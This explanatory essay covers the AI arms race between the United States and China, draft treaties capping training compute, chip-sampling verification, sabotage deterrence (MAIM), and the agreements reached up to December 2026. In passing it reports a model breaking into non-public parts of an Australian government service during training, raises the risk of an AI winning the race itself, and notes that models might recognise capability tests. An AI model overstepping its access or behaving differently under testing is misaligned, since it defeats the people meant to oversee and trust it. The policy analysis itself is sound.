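Whether racing is worthwhile depends on how much danger it adds. Suppose that a country which holds back has a 50 per cent chance of being first, with a 5 per cent chance of disaster, and that racing raises these to 80 per cent and 25 per cent. If the country values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at *v*, then holding back is worth 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5*v*) and racing is worth 0.75 × (0.8 + 0.2*v*). Racing is better only if *v* is less than about 0.38. With these numbers, someone should hold back if they think a rival's victory would be half as good as their own,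 but race if they think it would be as bad as extinction.

Critics also doubt that a victory would last. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI has no finish line, because rivals will copy each advance. It estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese models has shrunk from 12–14 months to two or three, even as the United States tightened its export controls. Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months is longer, but either lead would leave little time for safety work. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) points out that the brief American nuclear monopoly gave way to an arms race that led to the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy put the chance of war at between one in three and even. This precedent would matter less if superintelligence let the winner pull further ahead every month,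 as supporters of racing expect, but Rendall and colleagues warn that the winner might then be the AI itself rather than a state.

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks supporters of a race exactly what the winner should do next. Gwern imagines that the United States builds human-level AI a year or two before China. China now knows it can be done and starts a crash programme. The United States could try to wreck that programme by hacking, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes, share the technology, or just enjoy a year of rapid economic growth. Gwern doubts that a real government would carry out the more drastic plans, and does not count asking the AI for ideas as a plan.

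Aschenbrenner proposes negotiating from a position of strength. The United States tried this with the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union chose to build its own bomb. American negotiators might do better if they could offer China a share of the benefits and convincing evidence of the danger. But they could offer both before winning the race, when China would have less reason to fear that the agreement was meant to keep it permanently behind.

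## Proposals to slow or stop the AI race, and how far they have got

Researchers have proposed that governments limit AI training and inspect each other's data centres, threaten to sabotage any attempt at superintelligence, or build superintelligence together. Governments have adopted none of these ideas. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed only to keep talking about AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

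### A limit that inspectors can check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, published one of the most detailed draft agreements in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Aaron Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to keep the hardware in a registered, monitored building. The agreement would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder to detect.

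An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in training. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Colossus 2, which has the computing power of more than a million H100s, could in theory do so in under 40 minutes. An inspector who visited Colossus 2 once a month would learn very little, so a treaty would need either constant monitoring or records the owner could not fake.

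| What inspectors would count | How they could check | How a country could cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Follow them from the few factories that make them | Smuggle them, or hide old stock |
| Data centres | Satellite photographs, power use, visits | Use many small or underground sites |
| Training runs | Rerun random samples of the work | Disguise training as ordinary use of a finished model |
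| Research | Interviews and protection for whistle-blowers | Keep a small team secret |

In the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for inspectors to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it was working on, and its owner would keep records of the training. Inspectors would pick chips at random and rerun part of the recorded training to see whether it produced the same fingerprint. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned run, which would pass the limit in about a month. If inspectors check 300 chips, the chance that they miss all 1,000 is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

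Sampling works only on chips that inspectors know about. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024. Even the lowest figure is ten times the number of chips needed for the banned run in the example. Future chips could help inspectors locate them. A trusted computer would send each chip a message and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of that computer. But a chip that never replies could be broken or in a secret data centre.

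Under the draft, the coalition's technical body would carry out inspections, with help from members' intelligence agencies. Rivals would still worry about what inspectors might learn, as they do with weapons inspections. Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford University studied this problem in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) and concluded that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement without speculative new technology, though some methods would need a lot of preparation. Scher and colleagues think their own plan would have worked technically if governments had adopted it in 2025, but they admit that the political will did not exist.

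### How better algorithms weaken the limit

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit on operations restricts them less each year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Anson Ho and colleagues estimate that the number of operations needed falls about sixfold a year. The table shows how long it would take for 10²⁴ operations to be enough to produce a model that now needs 10²⁶.

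| Yearly saving | Time until 10²⁴ operations do the work of 10²⁶ |
|---|---|
| Sixfold | 2.6 years |
| Threefold | 4.2 years |
| Twofold | 6.6 years |

This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. A shortage of chips would slow research, because scientists need computing power to test their ideas. Restricting research directly would be harder, because inspectors cannot count ideas as they can chips, and a ban on studying more efficient algorithms would affect much of ordinary computer science.

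In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had usually overestimated how much computation the models took. California's law on frontier AI covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a treaty that copied its threshold would have missed most of that year's Claude models. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms, but still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

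Counting chips is therefore still worthwhile, but any limit on training would have to fall over time. A treaty could instead limit what models can do. That would address people's fears more directly, but inspectors could test a model only after someone had trained it, and the model might recognise the test.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that needs neither a treaty nor trust. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They argued that any great power would try to stop a rival from building superintelligence, escalating from spying on the project to secretly sabotaging its training runs, then to cyberattacks on its data centres or power stations, and finally to bombing them. A government that expected this would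 not try to win the race outright. They called this situation "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, and thought it already existed in a rough form.

"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper, argues that states can deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage rival AI projects. It proposes that governments make this deterrence more stable. Each side would announce in advance what it would do to a rival's project and when, build its data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to know that it was not rushing to build superintelligence.

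A government would first have to know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that spies might miss the decisive breakthrough or see one that had not happened. Suppose that in any year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is on the verge of superintelligence, and that intelligence agencies would detect a real attempt 80 per cent of the time but raise a false alarm in 10 per cent of other years. Only about 30 per cent of alarms would be right, so most attacks would hit a rival that was doing nothing unusual. If developers need fewer chips than outsiders think, as Kaplan's figures suggest, spies will find it even harder to tell a real attempt from ordinary work.

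Sabotage may also achieve less than its supporters hope. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them and kept enriching uranium. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the attack drove Saddam Hussein to start a more determined, secret nuclear weapons programme. AI would be harder to set back, because its researchers would still know their methods and might have copies of their models elsewhere.

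A country under attack might hit back at the attacker's data centres or at a more dangerous target. Supporters of MAIM can reply that an uncertain threat can still deter, and that leaders took great care to avoid nuclear war once they feared it. But nuclear deterrence protects against an attack that everyone would recognise, while MAIM would require a government to threaten war over a training run whose results nobody could predict. MAIM is more convincing as a warning of what frightened governments might do than as a way to keep the peace. That fear could, however, make inspections look attractive.

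### Building it together

In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits. Oppenheimer's group had proposed a nuclear authority based on the same idea in 1946. For molecular manufacturing, Phoenix and Treder similarly suggested a single international programme that would develop the nanofactory and then let people everywhere use versions with built-in restrictions.

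Sharing the prize gives competitors less reason to hurry. In the 2013 racing model with two teams and an enmity of 1, if the winner must give a third of its gains to the loser, the loser gets half as much as the winner and enmity falls to 0.5. If the teams know each other's capabilities and μ is 1, this raises the chance of a safe outcome from 33 to 58 per cent.

But a winner with a decisive advantage could refuse to pay. Its partners would need some protection beforehand, such as joint control of the chips that run the system. In a joint project, each side would also learn the other's methods, and a member might leave and use them alone. If the consortium held a world monopoly on superintelligence, whoever controlled the consortium could become as powerful as the winner of a race.

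Rival countries sometimes build technology together. The United States, China and Russia are all members of ITER, a fusion reactor project in France that grew out of a proposal by Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The project now expects to begin research in 2034. Fusion reactors offer no quick military advantage, so members have had little reason to leave and try to finish first. American politics would also make a joint AI project difficult. Since 2011, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on direct cooperation with China without special permission.

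### What governments and companies have agreed

None of the steps taken by early December 2026 legally obliges anyone to slow down.

| Step | Who has accepted it | What it commits them to |
|---|---|---|
| US–China AI dialogue, September | Both governments | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| Incident channel, September | Both governments | Setting up the channel, with no published rule on when to use it |
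| White House accord, September | Six American companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, with no legal penalty |
| Understanding on military AI, November | Trump and Xi, by the American account | Human involvement in major military operations, with no published text |
| Paris Call, November | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents |
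| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Nobody, since Congress has not passed it | Nothing yet |
| UN call for a global framework, November | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |

### The American and Chinese dialogue

American and Chinese officials talked about AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no result. They met again in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, four days before Xi arrived in Washington for a state visit. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent suggested that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. He presented this as a way to communicate, not as a treaty. The Americans kept chip export controls out of the talks, although Beijing has long wanted to renegotiate them. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the first AI dialogue within the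 two countries' trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026).

At the summit, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two governments then announced the dialogue and the incident channel. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both official statements. They are almost identical, except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI".

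Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that neither government has explained what counts as an incident or what each would tell the other. In a much clearer 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and risk war. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche's warning in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also mentions that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during training. If a model did the same to a Chinese ministry, American officials would have no agreed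 rule on whether to call Beijing.

Emergency calls between governments also help only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

The governments also disagree about where the talks should lead. China wants the United Nations to be the main forum for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Within days of the summit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

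Bessent gave a more favourable account on 10 November. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026) reports that he expected the two countries to compare how they review advanced models before release and how they keep people responsible for oversight. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list those subjects. The same article notes that Chinese ministries justified their proposed export controls partly by the risk of AI escaping control. This suggests that some Chinese officials take the danger seriously, or at least find it useful to say so.

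### Whether the November talks took place

The governments had promised another exchange in November but had not announced a date by the 17th. On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen, their third meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). According to the official Chinese account, Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and Trump for cooperation on "super intelligence" (Xiong, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the promised exchange took place or whether the leaders' conversation was meant to count as that exchange.

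The next day, Bessent said that the two leaders had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese account mentions only Xi's more general wish for AI to stay under human control. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). If China confirmed it, it would be broader than Xi's November 2024 agreement with President Biden that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It would restrict how armed forces use AI but not how fast anyone develops it.

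On the day he met Xi, Trump also told the summit of Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed global regulation that could stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days before the meeting, his government had tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In May he had said he did not think there would be any talks if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

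### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence dates from 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of six companies: Nvidia, which makes chips, and the AI developers OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what the companies agreed to do:

- monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into computer systems
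- have an internal team check that this monitoring works
- hire an independent auditor to check it too
- have an independent committee of the board oversee the results

These measures are sensible after the summer's cybersecurity incidents, some of which involved setup mistakes that an outside auditor might have noticed. But Trump called the accord "morally binding" and wanted the companies to police themselves. A company that ignored it would face embarrassment at most. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu, while David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

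The accord does not cover how fast companies develop AI, and no Chinese company signed it. It could still help a later treaty, because if American companies got used to outside auditors, international inspectors would have records to work from and people who knew how to read them.

### The bill in Congress and the wider declarations

The strictest proposal in the United States is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligence and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that it would make today's AI illegal. In November, Casar prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

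The Republicans' losses in the November midterm elections may help such a bill in the next Congress, but Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The bill would also bind only people under American law. Since American companies are ahead, it would take the leaders out of the race while it was in force. Supporters would then have to persuade China to stop too, and opponents would argue that the bill had given China its best chance to win.

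France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, along with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and seven other companies. Its promises are mild, with no deadlines or common limits on risk, but the United States and China, the two governments that matter most to the race, still did not sign. Neither did Google or Meta. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight. China's support for the UN might help him, but Trump's government has already rejected the idea.

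### Which obstacles remain

The incident channel could make an accidental war less likely. If an American model broke into a Chinese power company, a quick and believable warning might stop Chinese officials from treating the break-in as an attack. The channel would be useful even if both countries kept racing, much as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful while both sides built more missiles.

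The dialogue might also reduce disagreement about how dangerous AI is, because officials who see the same test results are more likely to reach similar conclusions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a greater fear of disaster makes a moratorium easier to sustain. But neither government has yet said it will share such results.

Little has been done about the other obstacles. Neither country has agreed to let the other inspect anything, so neither could show that it had stopped. No existing agreement would prevent a country from abandoning a pause, or set out how the others should respond if it did. The accord leaves companies as free to race as before. American officials still argue that safety depends on winning, and the new chip restrictions deepen the security dilemma.

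The American and Chinese governments could work on verification before they agree on any limit. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to test whether their instruments could verify compliance with a treaty both countries had signed in 1974 but not ratified. The experiment helped settle the technical argument, and the treaty took effect two years later. American and Chinese engineers could try something similar at one data centre in each country, using old chips and a model with no secrets in it. Neither side would have to slow down or trust the other, and both would learn whether the methods Shavit and Harack describe work against people trying to cheat.
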